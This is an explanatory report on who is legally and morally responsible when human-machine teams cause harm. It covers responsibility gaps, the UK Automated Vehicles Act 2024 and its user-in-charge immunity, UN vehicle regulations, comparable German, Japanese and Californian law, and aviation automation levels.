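# Who is responsible when human-machine teams act: regulatory guidance for civil and military autonomous systems

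## What does it mean to be responsible for what a human-machine team does?

People now share a lot of work with machines that make some of the decisions, such as cars that steer, ships that avoid collisions, software that suggests a diagnosis and drones that pick out targets. Legislatures, regulators, standards bodies and armed forces have written rules about who must answer when that shared work hurts someone. The word "responsible" is central to these rules, but it does not have the same meaning in all of them.

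In an invented case, a container port runs driverless yard tractors, and an operator in a control room watches eight of them on screens. A lorry driver climbs down from his cab and crouches to look at a tyre. The manufacturer trained the tractor's detection software mostly on pictures of people standing up, and the software fails to recognise him as a person. An alert reaches the operator two seconds before impact, while she is dealing with a fault on another tractor. The tractor hits the driver and breaks his leg. It would have halted in time if she had pressed stop at once.

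People mean different things when they ask who is responsible for the collision. An accident investigator wants to know what caused it, and the port's safety manager wants to know whose job it was to prevent it. The driver's lawyer is looking for someone who has to pay, and a prosecutor is looking for someone to charge. The driver himself may mostly want to know who deserves blame. Naming the operator could answer the investigator's question correctly but not the driver's, because the operator could have caused the collision without deserving blame for it.

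### Teams and autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions or takes actions in the world without a person directing each one. A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more partly autonomous machines that depend on each other's work and work toward a common goal. The operator and her tractors are such a team.

Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) define a human-machine team more strictly. In *What, Why and When?*, a study of military teams for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, they argue that a real team also needs shared mental models, two-way communication, fluid division of tasks and trust. They object that the British Ministry of Defence describes human-machine teaming so loosely that the label would cover a drone operator whose image-recognition software finds a target for the artillery. They consider that software a tool. A "loyal wingman",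 an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one, comes closer, though they thought the technology of early 2024 still fell short. The strict definition may well suit an engineer who wants to build a cooperative machine, but the loose one works better for questions of responsibility, because an operator and a machine can injure someone whether or not they share a mental model.

The label "human-AI team" covers arrangements with very little in common. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) collected 53 experimental papers on such teams and coded each team by how its members depended on one another, whether they could swap roles, who led and how they communicated. They identified five types, covering 42 studies from 41 of the papers.

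| Type of team | Studies | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One AI advises, one person decides | An AI suggests what a photograph shows and a person settles it |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different jobs share the lead | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer fly a reconnaissance mission |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI go back and forth, each needing the other, with one in charge | An AI drone looks for hostages and a person can take over its controls |
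| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead | Two players score goals together in a video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | A quiz team that includes an AI |

The counts reflect what researchers find convenient to study (17 of the studies used commercial video games), so they are poor evidence of how common each type is in ports or cockpits. The differences between the types matter more. A rule that the human makes the final decision and answers for it fits an AI assistant reasonably well, but makes little sense when the human and machine share the lead, because there may be no final decision. Hughes and Habli warn that a finding about leadership in one type is unlikely to carry over to another. They expect the same problem for regulators, who are used to overseeing the parts separately, such as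 a qualified clinician and an AI medical device. The port operator's case is harder still, because the closest study in their sample, in which a person corrected the movements of five drones, fitted none of the five types.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, start from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and take four meanings of "is responsible for" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The actor can be an AI-based system, an individual or an institution, and the occurrence can be a decision, action, omission or consequence. It helps to be precise about the occurrence because the operator may be responsible for not pressing stop without being responsible in every sense for the broken leg that followed.

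Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. An actor has it by being a cause of the event, even if not the only or main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest testing for it with the NESS condition ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), under which a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were jointly enough to produce the event and would not have been enough without it. For the collision, one such set is a crouching man, a detector that missed him, a tractor moving at that speed, and no stop command. The failed detection and the operator's silence both pass the test. The manufacturer's choice of training pictures and the port's decision to give one person eight tractors probably do too. The test is deliberately broad and does not rank causes.

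Role-responsibility exists before anything goes wrong. It consists of the tasks, legal duties and moral duties that come with a role. Here the framework offers criteria for judging whether an assignment is a sensible one:

- the description of the role should be clear;
- the role should suit its context;
- the person should be able to carry it out with the abilities and support they have;
- it should not conflict with their other tasks or duties.

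Watching the tractors was clearly the operator's task, but a person may not be able to watch eight of them and react within two seconds. Porter and colleagues give a similar example of an unrealistic role, in which a person is expected to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

A person who is legally liable can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. Criminal liability generally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or knowledge, although some regulatory offences do not require the mental element. For civil liability, the framework concentrates on negligence as common-law countries understand it. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The lorry driver might also sue the manufacturer over a defective product,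 or the port as the operator's employer, since employers can be liable for wrongs their employees commit at work.

Moral responsibility has two stages, attributability and accountability. An event is attributable to an actor who caused it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. It is then fair to ask for the actor's reasons. Accountability, which makes blame fair, also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or of the ordinary standard of care and respect for others. The operator probably could not practically have chosen otherwise in those two seconds, while whoever decided on eight tractors per operator had weeks to consider that decision.

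The four senses depend on one another. Legal liability and moral attributability both require causal responsibility. Liability also requires a legal duty, and accountability requires a moral duty or standard. None of these conditions is sufficient. Finding a cause therefore does not establish liability or blame, but many people take it to do so, and NHS England has advised its patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all.

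This scheme fits negligence better than it fits the rest of the law. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, point out that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as with the employer above. Strict liability for a defective product does not require a breach of a duty of care. Lawmakers can choose to separate liability from the other senses of responsibility.

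Porter and colleagues take it as a premise that a machine such as the tractor can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have legal or moral duties. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and on their account a machine is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Companies can have both kinds of duty. An inquiry into liability or blame therefore cannot end with the finding that the software failed, because somebody specified, tested, bought and maintained that software.

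Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, base this premise on a different argument, that praise and punishment are pointless for a thing that neither can affect. They also allow that moral practices change over time. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the practical worry that AI agents could multiply through the economy with no identifiable person or company responsible for them. This problem is serious for anonymous software but unlikely to arise with a yard tractor that has a registered owner.

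Porter and colleagues remark that human-AI teams might one day count as a separate kind of actor, but leave the idea out to keep the framework usable. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people who work with swarms of robots, goes further and treats how the whole team acts as the central question, with moral responsibility spread across roles, procedures and training. This is an attractive description of how such teams work, but it has an obvious flaw as a basis for liability. The port's team has no money or insurer, so any judgment against it would have to fall on its human or corporate members anyway.

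### Many hands, missing hands and the nearest hand

Guidance writers must account for the many people who contribute to what a human-machine team does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, with public officials in mind, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had made choices that left the ship vulnerable. Several people were morally responsible, but it was hard to know who was responsible for what, and how much. Machine learning adds more contributors, among whom Ryan and colleagues count the people who gather training data, write open-source libraries and supply cloud services. Thompson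 proposed creating oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different entities.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person or organisation seems to meet the conditions of responsibility. It is a more radical worry than the problem of many hands, in which responsible people exist but are hard to identify.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines, where responsibility follows control and the manual determines who has control. The operator is responsible while the machine behaves as the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Matthias then imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss. In a second case, the vehicle's software learns from the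 terrain it crosses and chooses its own route, and the vehicle again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on experience the machine gathered after it landed. A machine that learns by trial and error will make errors as it learns, so an error no longer proves that someone built it badly. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

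The systems in his best examples keep learning after delivery. A manufacturer that trains its software once and then freezes it has a weaker claim to ignorance, because it can test the product it sells, although it cannot test everything. Porter and colleagues stress that engineers use machine learning precisely where they cannot write a full specification, which leaves some uncertainty about how even a well-tested system will behave.

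*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* opposes both the pessimists who would halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, since both assume that a gap exists. Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technology. This is easier to accept for some parts of responsibility than for others. People can still demand explanations and changes after an accident, but blame requires control and knowledge, even when people want someone to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann argue more moderately that autonomous systems need not produce a gap and that a gap, if one did appear, would not necessarily be a problem.

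Much of this dispute comes from mixing up different senses of responsibility. Matthias, for example, says he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility as one. But a legislature can close the legal gap by making a company pay regardless of fault, and a moral gap might remain because no statute can make a blameless person blameworthy. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* divides the responsibility gap into four: there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision, no explanation from public bodies to citizens, or nobody aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. Guidance can help most with the last of these, because a regulator can assign the job of prevention in advance, even while philosophers disagree about blame.

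Assigning the job to a human operator risks making that person take the blame for a failure of the wider system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term moral crumple zone for this position. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the human operator's expense (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). In the legal counterpart, called a liability sink, the nearest operator bears the liability, often because that person is the easiest to sue.

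Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, misled by the readings they had, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she objects that the story left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had let a known fault in the pipes continue.

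These difficulties are reasons both for and against naming a responsible person in the rules. If the rules name nobody, the lorry driver faces many companies that blame each other. Naming the operator gives the driver an immediate answer, but it may be wrong. The criteria for role-responsibility offer a partial check, because they can be used before any accident to assess whether the named person could do what the rules expect.

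### Kinds of guidance and what they bind

How much any of this helps the injured driver depends on what sort of document the rule appears in.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds everyone within its scope and can create crimes, grant rights to compensation and shift liability from one party to another. A British port, for example, would have to comply with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Ryan and colleagues explain that this Act sets general duties towards employees and other people whom an organisation's activities may affect, and that breaching those duties can bring criminal penalties.

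Regulations are more detailed rules that a minister or agency makes under powers from a statute. They have the force of law but cannot go beyond those powers. They can assign responsibility to specific people. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) noted that US Federal Aviation Administration regulations make pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it. In the European Union, however, a "regulation" is legislation that applies directly in every member state, such as the AI Act.

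A code of practice sets out how people can meet their legal duties. Breaking a code is usually not an offence in itself, but a court can give the breach significant weight. Under the 1974 Act, a defendant who did not follow a relevant approved code generally has to show that they complied with the law in some other way.

Standards bodies write technical standards, such as ISO 26262 for the electronics in cars. These bind a company only if a law or contract makes them compulsory. Even when they aren't compulsory, courts may use them, along with expert evidence, to decide how far a duty extended and whether someone fell short of it. Ryan and colleagues add that published guidance can be the deciding factor in a liability claim. They found that this works poorly for machine learning, which had many standards but little consensus on good practice. The tractor's manufacturer could therefore follow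 every standard it knew of and still not be sure that a court would find its training pictures acceptable.

A military directive is an instruction from a defence ministry or commander to their own organisation. It binds service personnel and officials through the chain of command, and contractors only through their contracts. If the tractor had belonged to an army, a directive might have required a named officer to accept the risk of running it, and the army could discipline an officer who ignored that requirement. The directive alone would not entitle the lorry driver to compensation. He would need a claim under a statute or the ordinary law of negligence, and a court willing to hear that claim against the armed forces.

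## Who is responsible for a self-driving road vehicle?

Under road traffic law, the driver has traditionally been the first person held responsible for an offence or a collision. An automated vehicle may have nobody at the wheel, or somebody who is not watching the road. Several legislatures have therefore specified in advance which people and companies are responsible in the driver's place. Britain has done this in the most detail, in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

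The Act would not have helped the lorry driver with the broken leg, because it regulates vehicles on roads and in other public places, and a fenced container yard is normally neither. It does cover similar teams, including those in which people look after several vehicles from a control room. Ministers still need to make regulations before most of the Act's provisions can work, and no vehicle in Britain can be authorised under it yet.

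### Which vehicles drive themselves

Engineers usually describe automation by six levels defined by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Up to Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but a person is still the driver and must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi that works in one city, can reach a safe stop without anyone's help. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere.

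British law uses a legal test instead of the levels. Under the Act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its designers intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a vehicle can pass even if it has some collisions and commits some infractions. The result can also depend on place and conditions, so a car that passes on a dry motorway might fail on a village street in snow.

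The monitoring condition matters most for responsibility. If a car needs someone to watch the road, the law does not treat it as driving itself. That person is the driver and keeps all of a driver's liabilities, however much of the steering the car does. Another part of the Act reserves certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, which should make it harder for a manufacturer to let the owner of a Level 2 car believe the car drives itself.

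### The company, the person in the seat and the operator

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times, and a public register will name it. This entity, normally a company, has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It must be competent, of good repute and of good financial standing. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the regulations still to come, explains that the company needs enough money to update the software for the life of the vehicle, respond to regulators and pay any penalties or redress. The entity could be the carmaker or the firm that wrote the driving software. Requiring such an entity is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, since the companies have to settle who will answer to the regulator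 before the vehicle goes on the road.

The consequences for the company are mostly regulatory. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test, the transport secretary can issue a compliance notice, order redress or impose a fine. The transport secretary can also vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and needs only a single infraction to do so without the company's agreement. But the Act does not make the company the driver, so a prosecutor can't charge it with careless driving. It risks prosecution mainly for misleading regulators about safety or ignoring their notices.

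The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not controlling it while an authorised user-in-charge feature is on. The Department for Transport says this person must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a licence, be under the alcohol and drug limits, and be able to take over in the time allowed. They don't have to watch the road and can use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off if they need to drive, but they still can't use a mobile phone.

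Some vehicles will not need anyone aboard who can drive. A licensed no-user-in-charge operator will oversee their journeys and be generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The Department for Transport's examples include breakdowns, badly secured loads, passengers in difficulty and emergencies in which the police need to talk to somebody. An operator may contract out maintenance or remote staffing but keeps ultimate legal and regulatory responsibility. One company may be both the operator and the authorised self-driving entity.

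The port company that ran the control room was in roughly this operator's position, and the woman at the screens would have been a remote assistant. The Department for Transport thinks such assistants might identify an object or suggest a path, but that none of their tasks should be safety-critical. It also thinks the driving system should keep "final responsibility" for how the vehicle drives. Software can't have a legal duty, so in practice that responsibility has to belong to the authorised self-driving entity. Someone who steers and brakes from a remote centre is in a different position and would need a driving licence. The department also asked, without proposing an answer, what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may support at once. The port company set its own limit when it gave one person eight tractors. On the road, the limit may become a condition of the operator's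 licence.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* supports these roles with new offences. A person commits a crime by using a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is on and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. Causing or permitting that use is also a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. The accused has a defence if they prove they did not know the facts and could not reasonably have been expected to know them.

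The Act also applies to people outside the vehicle. In England and Wales, someone who creates a danger in the road can be imprisoned for up to 14 years if it causes an automated vehicle to commit an infraction that kills or seriously injures a person. The old offence of fitting unsuitable parts now also covers installing software. The law does less to define who is competent to repair these vehicles. After MPs debated automated vehicle safety in November 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reported that the IMI, the motor industry's professional body, wanted compulsory competence rules for technicians.

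### The user-in-charge's immunity

Section 49 of the Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of any enactment, so Parliament did not have to rewrite every rule that mentions a driver. To avoid unfairness, section 47 provides that the user-in-charge does not commit an offence that arises from the way the vehicle is driven, including its use of signals and lights. This immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge is still guilty of a drink-driving offence.

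Section 49 also protects the user-in-charge. The law judges them as it would judge a driver who acted as they did, and does not attribute the vehicle's behaviour to them unless they caused it. A user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat no longer meets the definition of that role, but still counts as the driver until someone else takes over or the feature turns off. On the wording of the Act, they would keep a driver's duties but lose the immunity for anything the vehicle did after they moved.

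Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

- **Late takeover.** The vehicle has issued a proper transition demand, which is a timed demand that the user-in-charge take control, and the time has run out.
- **Parking.** The offence arises from where the vehicle is standing, and the user-in-charge chose to leave it there.
- **Tolls.** The vehicle entered or stayed on a road or in an area without payment of the charge.
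- **Tampering.** The feature is on somewhere, or in conditions, outside its authorisation because the user-in-charge deliberately interfered with the vehicle's equipment, or knew that someone else had.

People can avoid the parking, toll and tampering exceptions fairly easily. The late-takeover exception is harder to justify, because it depends on what a person can do in the few seconds after an interruption. Experiments can partly answer whether people can take over in time, but the Act also provides some protection. Section 7 obliges the transport secretary to set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand to take over, with particular regard to disabled users. The period allowed must be long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then take it. The vehicle must keep driving safely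 and legally until the period ends, give a further alert when it does, and then deal safely with the situation if the person still has not responded.

Under section 51, a defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the late-takeover exception does not apply. In an English criminal court, the standard of proof for this is normally the balance of probabilities. A driver who says "the car was driving" therefore needs evidence, most of which will be in the vehicle's data recorder. The section places no similar burden on the defendant for parking, tolls or tampering.

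### A handover, second by second

In another invented case, a nurse is going home on a motorway in a car with an authorised user-in-charge feature. The handover period is ten seconds. She is reading on the built-in screen when the car approaches roadworks that it can't handle.

| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 17:59:00 | The nurse is driving | The nurse, like any driver |
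| 18:00:00 | She switches the feature on | The company, from now on; the nurse only if the car was in an obviously dangerous state when she switched the feature on |
| 18:05:00 | The car breaks the speed limit | The company, through regulatory sanctions |
| 18:20:00 | The car issues a transition demand | Still the company |
| 18:20:10 | The period ends, the car sounds a further alert, and she has not moved | The nurse loses her immunity |
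| 18:20:14 | The car has stopped in its lane and a motorcyclist hits it | It depends on whether the car dealt safely with her failure to respond |

If the car slowed gradually, used its hazard lights and did everything else that its authorisation required, she has no immunity at 18:20:14. A prosecutor could charge her as a driver who did nothing for 14 seconds, but a conviction would not be certain. The court would consider her conduct, and it would probably judge a person who ignored the alerts to finish a chapter very differently from one who had fainted.

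Suppose instead that the car braked hard in the fast lane, breaching the requirement to deal safely with an unanswered demand. Section 48 then restores her immunity, even though the time has run out, if the act that would otherwise be an offence resulted from that breach. She also has a much lighter burden, needing only enough evidence to raise the issue, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. This makes sense, because a passenger reading a book is in no position to prove a fault in the car's stopping software.

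The demand itself may also have been defective. If the nurse is deaf and the car only beeped, the car may not have issued a demand "in accordance with authorisation requirements", and the late-takeover exception would not apply. This time, however, she would bear the burden of proof.

Finally, she may have grabbed the wheel at 18:20:06 and hit the motorcyclist a second later because the car had already steered too close to him. She would then have been the driver at the moment of impact, but section 47 still protects her if the collision resulted from something the car did earlier and did not also result from her failure to meet the standard of a careful and competent driver.

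Oddly, that last condition treats two people differently even though each of them, along with the car, caused a collision. A person who takes over and drives badly loses the protection if their bad driving contributed to the offence, but a person who sleeps through the demand can keep it if the offence resulted from an unsafe response by the car, even if their sleeping also contributed. This difference could matter to a defence lawyer.

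### How long should the handover last?

The ten seconds in the nurse's case come from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. According to the Department for Transport's summary, the vehicle must give the person at least ten seconds to respond, with clear visual and audible warnings, and must stop safely if they do not. The department calls this a de facto international benchmark. The British Act does not specify the period, leaving it to regulations and technical standards.

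A newer and much broader UN regulation on automated driving systems set no minimum period in the draft that the Department for Transport described in late 2025. Instead, the manufacturer had to justify its choice in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The regulation as a whole relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

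A single number is easy to apply, because the nurse, her insurer and a court could all work out when her immunity ended. But it is crude, because the same ten seconds would apply to an alert person on an empty road and to someone absorbed in a film in heavy traffic. A safety case can account for these differences, but it lets a company with an interest in the answer make the first proposal for the length of the period, which also decides when criminal liability can pass from the system's side to the person in the seat. An approval authority has to accept the company's argument, which gives some protection. Britain could also keep its own minimum in its authorisation rules, and the department has asked whether it should.

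The new regulation is not yet law, although news reports have described it as adopted. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes these rules, approved it in June 2026. CTV News, in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, reported that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Those parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for matching rules under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition.

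After the vote, draft Regulation No. 185 goes through a treaty procedure. A notice that the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July 2026 gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force, at the earliest at the end of January 2027. The final text differs from the draft of late 2025. GlobalAutoRegs lists the last changes as mostly numbering and punctuation, but they also amend the requirements for data recording and for fallback, meaning what happens when the system can't continue. According to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), officials were still working on a guide to interpretation in the autumn. That guide could matter a good deal for handovers, because the effect of a rule without a numerical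 limit depends on what approval authorities accept as good evidence.

### The insurer pays first

The motorcyclist who hit the nurse's car will probably care more about his medical costs than about her immunity, so the important statute for him is the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Ordinary motor insurance covers a driver's liability to other people, so an injured person generally has to show that a driver was at fault. Under the 2018 Act, the Department for Transport explains, the insurer of an automated vehicle must compensate the victims if the vehicle caused the incident while driving itself. The victims can include the person in the driving seat, who usually could not claim on the policy after crashing an ordinary car.

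The insurer can then try to recover its money from whoever was legally responsible, such as another driver or, under product liability law, the vehicle's producer. Companies with lawyers and engineers still argue over faulty software, but only after the injured person has been paid. This is much better for victims than having to sue a carmaker. If insurers find it too hard to win against producers, though, they will bear the cost and pass it on to vehicle owners through higher premiums.

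A claimant still has to show that the vehicle caused the incident. A court may have to decide whether a car that drove perfectly "caused" an injury to someone who ran out in front of it. It did under the broad NESS test, but judges may well prefer a narrower meaning. Compensation may also fall if the injured person was partly to blame. The Department for Transport gives the examples of an owner who did not install software updates and a vehicle with an unsafe load, and expects the courts to decide these case by case. It is also working with the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, on a way to pay people hit by uninsured automated vehicles.

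Criminal and civil responsibility can fall on different parties here. The nurse lost her immunity at 18:20:10, but the car was arguably still driving itself at 18:20:14. If so, the motorcyclist could claim from her insurer under the 2018 Act whether or not the police charged her. If the feature had been off, the claim would depend on her own liability as a driver, and she would pay the excess, lose any no-claims discount and normally get nothing for her own injuries.

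### What Britain has not yet decided

The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until a Statement of Safety Principles is in effect, and both Houses of Parliament have to approve the first one. The government opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June 2026. Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament that day that the final version would go before it in 2027, subject to the results (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (*Automated vehicles*, 2026).

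The draft statement matters for responsibility because it describes what the authorised self-driving entity has to deliver. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes a level of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. Ten principles describe the behaviour expected of a vehicle, such as obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards in good time, taking particular care around vulnerable road users and staying within the limits of its design. A detector that could not recognise a crouching man would be hard to reconcile with several of these principles.

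Some people think the standard should be higher. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful" as the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and in 2025 several respondents called it unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The Department for Transport replies that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable standard above it, and that a stricter British rule would delay vehicles that could save lives. In support, it cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The department acknowledges that the result comes from one company and may not apply to others or to Britain. The research is reasonable evidence that the standard is achievable,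 but weak evidence on whether it should be higher.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small at first to give statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road, whereas assessors can test its behaviour beforehand. The Dutch vehicle authority has set a fairly concrete standard for such tests by defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport technology trade body, supported the British draft as a sensible foundation.

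The draft does not cover the handover of control from the vehicle to a user-in-charge. The Department for Transport reasons that the statement is about whether a vehicle can drive itself, and that other rules will cover handovers. Those rules do not exist yet. The call for evidence on authorisation, handovers, operator licensing, insurance data and sanctions closed in March 2026, and the department said in June that it would consult on the details of authorisation "in due course". The responsible parties are clear on paper, but regulations must still set the length of the transition period, what a company must do to remain an authorised self-driving entity, and how many vehicles one remote worker may look after.

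The Act also creates permits for passenger services and requires consent for those that resemble taxis, private hire vehicles or buses. A local body can keep a service off its streets by refusing consent, but giving consent does not make it responsible for how the vehicles drive. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examined possible criteria for consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the vehicles deal with emergency services.

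### Germany, Japan and California

Other jurisdictions assign the driver's role to different people. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, an individual who can deactivate it from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously but must respond when it signals a problem. If the vehicle can't continue lawfully, it has to put itself into a safe state, so the design doesn't depend on a human reacting in two seconds.

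German law divides duties among the technical supervisor, the manufacturer and the keeper, which is usually the business that runs the vehicle. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle meets the technical requirements. The keeper must maintain it, make sure that someone performs the supervision, and have insurance that covers the supervisor. The keeper also compensates victims without proof of fault, as German keepers of ordinary cars already do. The technical supervisor is more exposed than Britain's licensed operator because the German statute gives duties to an individual as well as to a company. Insurance protects the supervisor from ruinous claims but not from prosecution or public blame.

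Japan regulates the operator. Since April 2023 its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services at Level 4 with a permit from the prefectural public safety commission, the body that oversees the local police. The applicant submits a plan for the service and must appoint a chief of operations, who monitors the vehicles from aboard or from a remote centre. After a crash, the chief has to alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. The law would otherwise give these duties to a driver, and a machine can't perform them. The commission can suspend or revoke the permit if the operator breaks the rules. The Japanese permit is closest to Britain's operator licence, although Britain also makes a separate company responsible for the driving itself.

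California's system grew out of the permits that its Department of Motor Vehicles issues to manufacturers for testing and commercial deployment. For years this left a gap in traffic enforcement. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a vehicle appears to break a traffic law while driving itself. The manufacturer must then report the notice to the department.

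Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on what the Department of Motor Vehicles does with it. The department can suspend a permit, which costs a robotaxi company far more than any traffic fine. In October 2023 it suspended the permit of Cruise, then one of the two main robotaxi companies in San Francisco, after a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The department found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The human driver's part in causing the injury did not prevent the suspension, because the department was judging whether Cruise could be trusted to run its vehicles. It left the question of who owed the pedestrian compensation to civil law.

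## Who is responsible when pilots, ships' masters or clinicians work with autonomous systems?

British road law makes a company answer for the driving while a car drives itself. In aviation, shipping and medicine, by contrast, a licensed professional has long kept final responsibility while other people or equipment do much of the work. Under the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for aviation, the pilot-in-command is responsible for an aircraft whether or not they are handling the controls. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master. A shipowner may not stop the master from taking a decision needed for safety of life at sea. Doctors have no equivalent treaty, but they can be sued for negligence and lose their licence to practise.

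Regulators in all three fields have kept the professional's role. The new guidance mostly covers how much the machine may decide and what the professional must be able to see and do while it does so.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on how people in aviation might share work with machine learning systems. The paper isn't binding, but it shows companies what evidence the agency is likely to want before it approves a system. It classifies systems by what they do and by how much authority they leave to the "end user", such as a pilot or air traffic controller. Authority means being able to make a decision without the other team member's approval.

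| Level | What the system does | Authority the person keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Software sorts incoming information for a controller |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the person choose what to do | Full | Software suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the person's direction | Full | Software continues an automatic landing, but the pilot can still abandon it |
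| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot shares the work in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person in reserve | Limited, after an alert | One operator supervises a fleet of drones and can end a flight |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | Nobody takes part in the operation |

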